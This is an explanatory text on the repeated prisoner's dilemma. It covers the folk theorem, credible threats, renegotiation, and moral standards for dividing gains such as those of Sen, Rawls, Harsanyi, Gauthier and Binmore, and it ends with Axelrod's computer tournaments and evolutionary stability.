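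Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Sustaining cooperation with it takes more patience than with grim trigger, because a player who defects can restore cooperation after one round of punishment. If Row defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again, she gets 5, then 0 while Column retaliates, then 3 in each later round. If she had kept cooperating, she would have had 3 in each of the first two rounds. So she has no reason to defect only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. In general, δ must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(R − S) and the threshold for grim trigger. When δ is 0.6, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8.

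As δ rises, a pattern in which Row and Column take turns exploiting each other becomes stable before mutual cooperation does. The penalty for breaking the pattern is permanent defection. The player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 0 now, 5 next round, 0 after that, and so on, which is worth more than the 1 per round from permanent defection if δ is above 0.25. Players with a δ of 0.3 or 0.4 can therefore do better than constant defection, even though they can't sustain steady cooperation. Taking turns gives each player 2.5 a round over time, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

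### The folk theorem

Threats of permanent defection can support many other patterns, and the folk theorem describes how many. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

The theorem describes the average payoffs that sufficiently patient players can get in equilibrium. A pair of averages must meet two conditions, much like those in Tennenholtz's theorem about programs. The players must be able to produce it by visiting the four cells of the table in some proportion, and each player must get more than the minimum the other can hold them to, which is again 1 in the running example. These conditions are necessary because no equilibrium can give a player less than this minimum or give the pair averages they cannot produce. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) remark in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that, surprisingly, the conditions are also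 almost sufficient.

On a graph with Row's average payoff on one axis and Column's on the other, the pairs the players can produce fill a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). Removing the points that give either player less than 1 leaves a smaller quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33). Every point inside it is a stable outcome for some δ below 1. The Pareto-efficient points are those on the two edges that meet at (3, 3). Most stable outcomes are therefore inefficient, and some of the efficient ones are very unequal.

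*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) may contain the first published theorem of this type. In its equilibrium, everybody follows the agreed pattern until somebody deviates, then plays the one-shot equilibrium forever. This can sustain any average payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. Those payoffs fill the whole interior of the figure, because mutual defection also gives each player the lowest payoff that the other can force on them.

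In some other games, players can hurt one another more than the one-shot equilibrium does. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that harsher but temporary punishments can then support the remaining outcomes. After a deviation, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again. In the running example with δ = 0.75, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter a defector, who gains 2 points and then loses 1.5 and 1.125. Such a scheme always exists with two players but may not with three or more. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which all three players always receive the same payoff, so no player can be rewarded for punishing another.

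### A stable outcome that favours one player

An efficient and stable outcome can be very unequal. Suppose that both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Row gets 3, 5, 3, 5 and so on, an average of 4. Column gets 3, 0, 3, 0, an average of 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect for ever.

The outcome is Pareto-efficient because it lies on the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0), where anything that gave Column more would give Row less. To see whether it is also stable, we need to consider two kinds of round from Column's side.

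- In an even round he is supposed to cooperate with a defector. If he does, he gets 0 now and 3 next round, and so on, which is worth 3δ/(1 − δ²). If he refuses, he gets 1 in every round from now on. Going along with the pattern is better once δ is above 0.5.
- In an odd round he is tempted to take 5 from a cooperating Row. If he keeps to the pattern, he gets 3 now, then 0, then 3, which is worth 3/(1 − δ²). If he defects, he gets 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the pattern is at least as good if 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which means that δ must be at least (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84.

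Column is therefore more likely to rebel in the fair rounds than in the ones in which Row exploits him, because that is when there is something to grab. Row has less to complain about and needs only a δ of about 0.37. Above 0.84, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. (The averages of 4 and 1.5 ignore discounting. If we weight each round by δ, they are about 3.9 and 1.6 at δ = 0.85, and they approach 4 and 1.5 as δ approaches 1.)

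Column accepts this because he would otherwise get 1 a round. He would much prefer that both always cooperate, which is also stable at the same δ, but he can't bring that about by changing only his own strategy. The theorem doesn't explain how the players came to follow Row's pattern and not its mirror image. Extortion strategies even let one player hold the other to a fixed share of the gains, but these are best discussed with the computer models in which researchers discovered and tested them.

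Constant defection also stays stable at every δ. If Column defects whatever Row does, Row can only lose by cooperating, however patient she is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is an equilibrium for any frequency of mutual cooperation between never and always.

This makes the theory hard to refute by watching people play. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that equilibrium puts almost no restriction on what an observer might see over a finite stretch of an endless game. For example, Row could exploit Column for ten rounds without retaliation before both cooperate forever. This can be an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.9 and permanent defection follows if Column refuses to be exploited. An economist who says that two firms are "in equilibrium" therefore tells us very little unless she specifies which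 equilibrium.

### The stag hunt inside the repeated game

If several outcomes are stable, we need some other way to judge which one the players are likely to reach. We can start by letting each player choose only between grim trigger and constant defection. At δ = 0.75, two grim-trigger players get 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 each, and two constant defectors get 4 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, worth 8 in all. The grim-trigger player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, worth 3.

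| | Column: grim trigger | Column: constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Row: constant defection** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt, like the game of choosing dispositions that came out of Gauthier's argument. Row does better to play grim trigger if Column plays it (a payoff of 12 instead of 8), and to defect if he always defects (4 instead of 3). She will now cooperate if she trusts Column enough, whereas in the one-shot game she had no reason to cooperate even if she was sure he would.

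If *q* is the probability Row assigns to Column playing grim trigger, then grim trigger is worth 12*q* + 3(1 − *q*) to her and constant defection is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Grim trigger is better if *q* is above 0.2. For other values of δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Confidence in the other player needed for grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
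| 0.9 | 6% |

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced a test for such cases in 1988, which they called risk dominance. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant outcome is the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. At δ = 0.75, grim trigger averages 7.5 against such an opponent and constant defection averages 6, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant. The two strategies do equally well when the required confidence is exactly 50%, at δ = 0.6. The general threshold is

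(T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

When the discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is stable, but a player with no idea what the other will do should defect. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) found that such cases make up a significant share of the possible combinations of payoffs and discount factors, and concluded that economists had been too quick to treat cooperation as plausible whenever it was an equilibrium.

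The new threshold also depends on S, unlike the old one, (T − R)/(T − P). Suppose S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, falls from 0 to −2. Two players who trust each other can still sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.5, because neither expects to receive S. But the threshold for risk dominance rises from 0.6 to about 0.71, because a player who is unsure of the other has more to lose by cooperating.

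Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, defended comparing only two strategies out of infinitely many on the ground that constant defection is the only equilibrium that is completely safe. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from axioms about how players should choose between equilibria, and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment. However, conversation can reduce players' uncertainty about each other, and Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a different critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose their strategies.

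### Credible threats

All the stable outcomes so far rely on threats. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody wants to deviate as the game actually unfolds. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so the equilibrium can rely on a threat that nobody would carry out. In 1965, Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everybody follows their strategy.

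Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose both players use it, δ is 0.75, and Row defects once by mistake. In the next round, Column is supposed to retaliate while Row, who copies Column's last move, cooperates. They then swap roles every round, forever. Column gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 11.4. If he cooperated instead of retaliating, both would return to steady cooperation, worth 12 to him, so he would rather not carry out the threat. The same is true for any δ above 2/3, and below 2/3 tit-for-tat was not stable in the first place.

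Grim trigger passes this test, provided that a player who defects keeps defecting afterwards. Once both players are defecting for ever, neither gains by cooperating alone, so the threat is credible. But if a player who had just defected waited for the other to defect before doing so again, she would cooperate for one more round and get 0 when she could have had 1. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* therefore defines the strategy so that a defection by either player sets off the punishment.

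Subgame perfection restricts strategies, but it narrows the outcomes only slightly here. Constant defection is subgame perfect at any δ. Row's unequal pattern is also subgame perfect when δ is above 0.84, because the penalty for leaving it, mutual defection, is credible.

### Renegotiation

Even a credible threat may fail if the players can renegotiate. Suppose again that δ = 0.75 and both players use grim trigger, and that Row has just defected. Permanent defection from the next round on would be worth 4 to each player, while a return to cooperation would be worth 12 to each. If Row proposes a fresh start, Column has good reason to agree, since refusing would hurt him too. But if Row can count on his agreement, the threat no longer deters her. Defecting gives her 5 now and a fresh start next round, which is worth 5 + 0.75 × 12 = 14, more than the 12 from cooperating.

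Subgame perfection only considers whether one player would back out of a punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that this is not enough if the players can talk, because they could agree to drop the punishment together. Theorists often assume that players will agree on a good equilibrium at the start, and it would be odd if the same players could not do so again after somebody had cheated.

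They proposed two tests. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which both players would prefer to switch to what the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails this test, since after a defection both would prefer to act as if it had not happened. Constant defection passes because it prescribes the same thing after every history. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, there is no history after which both players would prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

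Cooperation can pass both tests if the punishment hurts only the offender. Suppose a player who defects has to cooperate in the next round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. We can check each step at δ = 0.75.

- Row gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, worth 2.25 today, so she does better not to defect.
- If she has defected, accepting the penalty is worth 0 + 0.75 × 12 = 9. Refusing gets her 1 now and the same penalty a round later, worth 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75. She accepts.
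- Column gets 5 during the penalty and cooperation after it, worth 14. He would get only 12 by letting her off, so he won't agree to.

Farrell and Maskin showed that in the prisoner's dilemma, when δ is close to 1, every pair of averages that gives both players more than mutual defection passes the weak test, but only the Pareto-efficient pairs pass the strong one. So if patient players can always talk and always find a better agreement when there is one, constant defection is no longer stable in this stronger sense. Row's pattern is still stable because its averages of 4 and 1.5 are efficient, and Column has no alternative to offer that Row would also prefer.

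How unequal a division can be and still pass the weak test depends on the game. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, an efficient division of the profits passes only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the total. If the firms compete on quantity, each must get at least one ninth. The prisoner's dilemma allows more inequality because the victim of a defection can hold the offender to the minimum payoff while earning a high payoff.

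An early version of the theory included the claim that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was not renegotiation-proof. Eric van Damme proved that it is, for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect, as Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof of the general theorem about the weak test and repaired it under slightly stronger conditions. The penalty scheme above does not depend on that theorem, since its steps follow directly from the payoffs.

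How much renegotiation rules out depends on whether a new agreement cancels the old one. Farrell and Maskin assume that it does. Peter DeMarzo assumed in 1988 that any player can insist on returning to the original agreement at any time, and under that assumption renegotiation rules out far less. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the whole subject as a longstanding challenge. Farrell and Maskin themselves doubted that their tests were right for three or more players, because a smaller group could then make its own deal.

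## What moral argument adds to stability and efficiency

Patient players who are free to renegotiate can still end up in Row's unequal pattern, in which she averages 4 and Column averages 1.5. The pattern is stable and Pareto-efficient, but most people would call it unfair, because each player could have had 3. Defending that judgement requires a moral standard, and philosophers and economists disagree about which one to use. Some also doubt that an outcome has to be efficient to be good.

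### Why efficiency is too weak a standard

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out in his book *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that a society can be Pareto-efficient while some people live in misery and others in luxury, as long as nobody can help the poor without taking something from the rich. The cell in which Row exploits Column is a two-person version of this, since it is efficient even though Column gets 0.

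Sen blamed economists' preoccupation with efficiency on their refusal to compare one person's good with another's. The philosopher John Broome made the same complaint in his London Review of Books review of Sen's *On Ethics and Economics*, but the two disagreed about whether such comparisons are ethical judgements. Sen thought it was not an ethical judgement to say, for example, that Column would gain more from a move to 3, 3 than Row would lose. Broome was less sure, because we need these comparisons to weigh gains against losses when a change helps some people and harms others.

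Efficiency rules out even less in a large society, where almost any change makes somebody worse off. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) claims to prove that every state of the world is Pareto-optimal in all but extreme real situations. If that is right, efficiency cannot help a government choose between policies.

Sean Ingham, quoted in *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, remarks that economists typically find it indisputable that a good law or policy must be Pareto-optimal, though few would claim that Pareto optimality is enough to make it good. Sen's other criticism is that a good outcome does not have to be efficient.

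### When efficiency conflicts with rights

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste. Suppose we respect each man's right to decide what he reads, and also any preference the two share.

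1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

The ranking is circular. Whichever of the three options we choose, we either override somebody's right or reject an option that both men prefer. Sen proved that this problem is general, and *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2019) sets out the conditions. No rule for ranking three or more options can always respect unanimous preferences, give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options, and avoid circular rankings. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is not acceptable as a universal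 rule.

In 1975 the economist Ben Fine noticed that the two readers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each has a copy of the book and cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself, we can use the payoffs from the running example to show this, with Prude's listed first.

| | Lewd leaves the book alone | Lewd reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads it** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Prude leaves it alone** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

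Prude cooperates by reading and Lewd cooperates by not reading. Each player's dominant strategy is to do as he likes with his own copy. Lewd therefore reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

The payoffs are the same as before, but the moral verdict may well be different. Hardly anybody would defend the result when Bill and Rose both keep their caps. But when Prude and Lewd each read what they like, many people would say that this is how things should be, even though both men would rather swap. We can't distinguish these cases from a payoff table, because they differ in why the players want what they want and in which choices are theirs to make.

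One reply to Sen is that Prude and Lewd could make a deal. If Prude freely agrees to read the book in return for Lewd's leaving it alone, the deal violates nobody's rights. Sen later objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was reading, which would intrude on his private life. Saari and Petron point out that repetition could make the deal enforce itself, since tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when players are patient enough. That would make the deal stable, but it would not show that Prude ought to read novels he detests so that Lewd can't enjoy them.

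Saari and Petron also propose a limit on rights. They say that a choice imposes a "strong negative externality" on another person if that person ranks the two options in the opposite order, with at least one other option between them. Each reader does this to the other. When Prude chooses "nobody" over "Prude", he picks Lewd's last choice over Lewd's first, and when Lewd chooses "Lewd" over "nobody", he picks Prude's last choice over Prude's first. They proved that everyone suffers at least one such externality in every circle of Sen's kind, and that the circles disappear if no one has the final say over a choice that imposes one.

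They compare this limit to laws against loud music. But in Sen's story, the limit would take away both men's right to decide what they read. Loud music keeps the neighbours awake, whereas Prude suffers only from knowing what Lewd is reading, and liberals want rights in large part to protect people from others' disapproval.

Although Sen's paradox resembles the prisoner's dilemma, the University of Georgia lecture slides *Prisoners' dilemma* note that each can occur without the other. Two factories that pollute each other's water, for example, may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but this is not a case of Sen's paradox because neither has a private right to pollute.

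### Dividing the gains

When no rights are at stake, we can compare moral standards by asking how each would divide the gains from cooperation. The options are the pairs of average payoffs that Row and Column can reach in the repeated game.

Total welfare and the worst-off rule select (3, 3) here too, if a point is worth the same to both players. Column loses 1.5 points for each point Row gains in a move from (3, 3) towards (5, 0).

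Nash proposed a different rule in 1950, now known as the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from the fallback, meaning what each player gets if they fail to agree. Each player's gain is the difference between the agreement and the fallback, and the solution is the agreement for which the product of the two gains is largest. Nash derived this rule from four conditions:

- The agreement is Pareto-efficient.
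- If the players' situations are identical, they get the same.
- The agreement does not depend on the units in which we measure either player's payoffs.
- If the players lose some options that they would not have chosen anyway, the agreement stays the same.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Because of the third condition, his solution needs no exchange rate between the players' payoffs. Multiplying Column's payoffs by 10 moved the largest total to another cell, but it multiplies every product of gains by 10, so the largest product stays in the same cell.

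With a fallback of (1, 1), each player gains 2 points at (3, 3), so the product of their gains is 4. No other feasible pair gives a higher product, and all three rules select (3, 3).

Now suppose that Row has found another partner, so that her fallback is 2 while Column's is still 1. On the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0), if Row gets *u*, Column gets 7.5 − 1.5*u*. The product of the gains is

(*u* − 2)(6.5 − 1.5*u*),

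which is highest when *u* = 9.5/3, or about 3.17. Column then gets 2.75. The players can produce these averages by cooperating in eleven rounds out of twelve and letting Row exploit Column in the twelfth.

Row gets a larger share because she has less to lose if the talks fail, not because she has contributed more to the joint enterprise. Bargaining power can thus influence a division that otherwise looks impartial. Total welfare and the worst-off rule still select (3, 3), which Row would accept if she had to, since 3 is better for her than 2.

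### Whether bargaining power should count

Gauthier thought that fair terms are those rational people would agree to. In *Morals by Agreement*, where he also defended constrained maximisation, he based morality on mutual advantage and used the prisoner's dilemma as his central example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his interest in the game to the fact that each player gains more from the other's cooperation than they lose by cooperating in return. In the running example, the gain is 3 or 4 points and the loss is 1 or 2.

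Gauthier measured each person's gain as a share of the most that person could have gained without leaving anyone below their fallback. He held that rational bargainers would make the smallest share as large as possible. With a fallback of (1, 1), either player could reach at most about 4.33, a gain of 3.33. Row's unequal pattern gives her a share of 90% and Column 15%, while (3, 3) gives both 60%. So Column would have had good reason to reject the pattern if they had negotiated beforehand, even though he does better to go along with it once it is in place.

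If Row's fallback is 2, Gauthier's rule gives her about 3.32 and Column 2.51, which is even better for her than Nash's solution. But Gauthier excluded from fallbacks anything people had gained by making others worse off. Row's better fallback counts if it comes from an honest offer elsewhere, but not if she got it by robbing Column.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied that bargaining strength could settle what is just. He criticized a 1955 example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which a pianist and a trumpeter live in adjoining rooms and spoil each other's music if they play at the same time. The trumpeter would rather have both play at once than neither, while the pianist has the opposite preference. The trumpeter therefore has the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to the pianist's 17. But preferring noise to silence does not entitle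 anyone to more evenings, and Rawls replied that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

Rawls proposed that we judge a society by the terms people would choose from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides from them who they will be. He argued that they would guard against ending up at the bottom, and so allow only inequalities that benefit the worst off. He meant this for the main institutions of a society, not for small games, but it applies straightforwardly to Row's pattern. Column gets 1.5 when he could have had 3, so the inequality does not benefit him and the pattern is unjust, whether or not Row has an outside offer.

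The economist John Harsanyi also used a veil of ignorance but reached a utilitarian conclusion. Someone with an equal chance of being Row or Column should expect 2.75 points a round from the unequal pattern and 3 from steady cooperation, so steady cooperation is better by only a quarter of a point.

Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more sharply if steady cooperation is not available and the alternative to the unequal pattern is for the players to take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 2.5. Rawls's rule favours taking turns, because the worse-off player then averages 2.5 instead of 1.5. Harsanyi's rule favours the unequal pattern, because its mean across the two players is 2.75, which is more than 2.5.

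Harsanyi's rule also depends on how we compare the players' payoffs. If each point were worth more than one and a half times as much to Row as to Column, total welfare would be higher under the unequal pattern than under steady cooperation, and highest if Row exploited Column in every round. Many critics of utilitarianism would take this as a reason to reject it. Harsanyi could answer that if the extra points matter that much more to Row, an impartial person would want her to have them.

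### Binmore on enforcement

Binmore takes a lot from both men but thinks they neglected enforcement. He uses "social contract" to mean the common understandings that let people coordinate their efforts. According to *Review of "Natural Justice" by Ken Binmore* (2024), he holds that a good social contract is stable, efficient and fair, and complains that most political philosophers ignore stability and efficiency.

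Stability comes first because, as Binmore (2007) argued in *The Origins of Fair Play*, only an equilibrium can survive without enforcement from outside the society. Courts and police don't change this, he says, because judges and police officers have their own interests, and the system fails in the long run if their duties conflict with those interests.

Binmore thinks that fairness evolved as a way of choosing among the many efficient equilibria that the folk theorem allows. He starts from food sharing. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die, but a hungry bat can get blood from a roostmate that it has helped before, so the bats in effect insure each other. Two people agreeing on such an arrangement would not know who would be lucky on a given day, so each would want terms they could accept whether lucky or unlucky. Binmore thinks that our ancestors extended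 this habit from "I might be the unlucky one" to "I might be you", and that this is why Rawls's original position appeals to people.

To see why enforcement matters, suppose Row could leave and get about 3.67 a round elsewhere, while Column would be left with 1. Row will not stay for 3, so (3, 3), the outcome Harsanyi and Rawls favor, requires a government that can compel her. Without one, the best agreement by either total welfare or the worst-off rule gives Row about 3.67 and Column 2. Nash's solution gives them exactly 4 and 1.5, as does Gauthier's if Row obtained her outside offer honestly. Two rational bargainers would now agree on this unequal pattern, which all four thinkers would reject if the players had equal fallbacks.

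Binmore concludes that people behind the veil would choose Harsanyi's utilitarian rule if an outside power enforced their agreement, and an egalitarian rule close to Rawls's if nothing did. Under the egalitarian rule, each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to their "social index", a number that reflects how their society weighs factors such as need, effort and status. If Row and Column have equal indices, they gain equally. The rules then compare as follows.

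| Rule | Fallback (1, 1) | Fallback (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (Harsanyi) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Worst off (Rawls) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Nash's solution | 3, 3 | 3.17, 2.75 |
| Gauthier's rule | 3, 3 | 3.32, 2.51 |
| Equal gains (Binmore, equal indices) | 3, 3 | 3.40, 2.40 |

In Row's unequal pattern, she gains 3 points over mutual defection and Column gains half a point. By Binmore's rule, this is fair only if her social index is six times his. Binmore thinks people learn these indices by imitating those they admire, and he accepts that the indices reflect who has power. Where people like Row have held power for generations, both players might find a six-to-one ratio natural.

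To Binmore's critics, this looks like an explanation of why people put up with injustice. He replies that nobody, himself included, has a source of moral authority. People who dislike the current arrangement can still push together for another, provided it is also an equilibrium. Column can point to steady cooperation as such an alternative. But Binmore also says that it was pointless to urge the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves. One can agree that such a campaign would have failed and still hold that slavery was wrong then. The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on the lecture, said that the theory seemed to him the work of two different Binmores, and that he was not convinced their ideas could be combined.

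### People outside the game

So far, only the interests of Row and Column have counted. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that many social norms work as solutions to prisoner's dilemmas. Cass Sunstein explains in *Where Do Norms Come From?* (The New Rambler) that, on her view, people in such a dilemma cannot easily reach the better outcome without a norm backed by sanctions. Examples include norms about paying income tax, keeping promises and not cutting across a neighbour's lawn. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, was unsure how strong the thesis was meant to be, since in places Ullmann-Margalit seems to claim only that these norms can be matched with prisoner's dilemmas.

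Ullmann-Margalit also recognised that some dilemmas should stay unsolved, including the two robbers' dilemma if they are guilty. A code of silence among thieves, with reprisals against informers, is a norm that solves their dilemma but harms everybody else.

To put this in numbers, suppose that the public loses *h* points if both robbers stay silent and nothing if both confess. The robbers together gain 4 points by staying silent (6 instead of 2), so total welfare is higher if they both confess whenever *h* is more than 4. But any *h* above zero means that moving from two confessions to two silences is no longer a Pareto improvement, because it makes the public worse off. Mutual confession is then efficient for society as a whole, even though it is inefficient for the robbers.

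The moral verdict on the robbers' silence depends on their guilt, which does not appear in the payoffs. The prosecutor's offer would give two innocent prisoners the same reason to confess, and in their case a norm of silence would be good.

Even the players may not want everybody to cooperate all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses herdsmen who share a pasture, where cooperating means keeping one's cow off the grass. The cows ruin the pasture if nobody cooperates, but the grass goes to waste if everybody does. The total payoff is highest when some of the herdsmen use the pasture, so a rule that made them all cooperate would leave them worse off than a looser one.

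### How the three properties combine

An outcome can be stable or unstable, efficient or inefficient, and desirable or undesirable. All eight combinations can occur, but two of them require a game in which players can randomise. If both players in the one-shot game toss a coin to decide, each averages 2.25. This outcome is unstable because either player could raise their own average to 3 by defecting for certain while the other still tosses a coin. It is also inefficient because both players would be better off if they both cooperated for certain.

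The other case is the game with T raised to 7, where both players average slightly more by cooperating with probability 5/6 than by always cooperating. But randomising this way creates a 28% chance that one of them ends up with 0. Someone who applies the worst-off rule to actual payoffs rather than averages will prefer that both always cooperate, even though this is inefficient. The last column of the table names the standard behind each moral verdict.

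| Stable | Efficient | Desirable | Example | Moral standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Steady cooperation in the repeated game at δ = 0.75 | Total welfare, worst off |
| yes | yes | no | Row's pattern of 4 and 1.5 at δ = 0.85 | Worst off, equal shares |
| yes | no | yes | Prude and Lewd each read what they like | Rights |
| yes | no | no | Bill and Rose both keep their caps | Total welfare, worst off |
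| no | yes | yes | Both cooperate in the one-shot game | Total welfare, worst off |
| no | yes | no | Row exploits Column in the one-shot game | Worst off, equal shares |
| no | no | yes | Both cooperate for certain in the one-shot game with T = 7 | Worst off, by actual results |
| no | no | no | Both toss a coin in the one-shot game | Total welfare, worst off |

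## Computer tournaments and models of evolving populations

The folk theorem allows so many stable outcomes that it offers little help in choosing a strategy without knowing the opponent's. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out which strategies work by holding a tournament. He invited experts on the game from several disciplines to submit computer programs, and 14 did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The possible payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

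Tit-for-tat got the highest average score. Anatol Rapoport, who had helped classify the 78 two-by-two games, submitted it. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which he opened to readers of computer magazines. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that all 62 entrants could learn from the first tournament. This time he kept the length of the matches secret so nobody could exploit a known last round. Every pair played five matches, which averaged 151 rounds each. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again and won again.

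Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent in a match. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it finishes each match either level or 5 points behind. But the programs that beat it by 5 points often did badly against each other, while tit-for-tat got close to 3 points a round with any program that cooperated. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to outscore the other player, and it is simple enough to understand.

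### Rerunning the tournament

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Many programs make random choices, so the results vary from run to run. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time, and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat, but it has ways to break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

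The field suited tit-for-tat because many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues then added up to four strategies at a time from a library of 209 later ones. Tit-for-tat still won between 60% and 85% of these tournaments, and the added strategies won less than 2%. When all 209 were added at once, however, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came only 16th out of 272. Most of the programs above it had been developed with machine learning, and they did well partly by exploiting weaker opponents.

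Mistakes also changed the ranking. When each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies, none of which did well in all kinds of settings. Axelrod's result is therefore good evidence that reciprocity does well among people who mostly reciprocate, but it does not show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general.

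### Evolutionary stability

The mix of strategies is fixed in a tournament but changes in an evolutionary model. Strategies that score well become more common, because their users have more offspring or other players copy them, and this changes how well each strategy scores afterwards.

Suppose everyone in a large population plays either tit-for-tat or constant defection, and they meet at random with δ = 0.75. The payoffs are the same as in the stag hunt between grim trigger and constant defection, so the same 20% threshold applies. Tit-for-tat spreads if more than 20% of the population plays it, and dies out if fewer do.

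In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith developed a test for whether a population can keep invaders out. A strategy A is evolutionarily stable if one of these conditions holds for every rival B:

- A scores more against A than B does.
- A and B score the same against A, but A scores more against B than B does against itself.

In the one-shot dilemma, defection passes by the first condition, since a defector gets 1 against a defector and a cooperator gets 0.

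Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded in 1981 that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if the future matters enough. It keeps out constant defectors, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that it can fail when two kinds of invader arrive together. The invaders are tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player. The table gives the payoff of the strategy on the left at δ = 0.75.

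| | Against tit-for-tat | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 12 | 12 | 8.6 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 11.4 | 14 | 4 |

Tit-for-tat retaliates against a suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second round on. If a few suspicious players are present, tit-for-two-tats therefore does slightly better than tit-for-tat and spreads. Once it is common, the suspicious players do best, with a score of 14.

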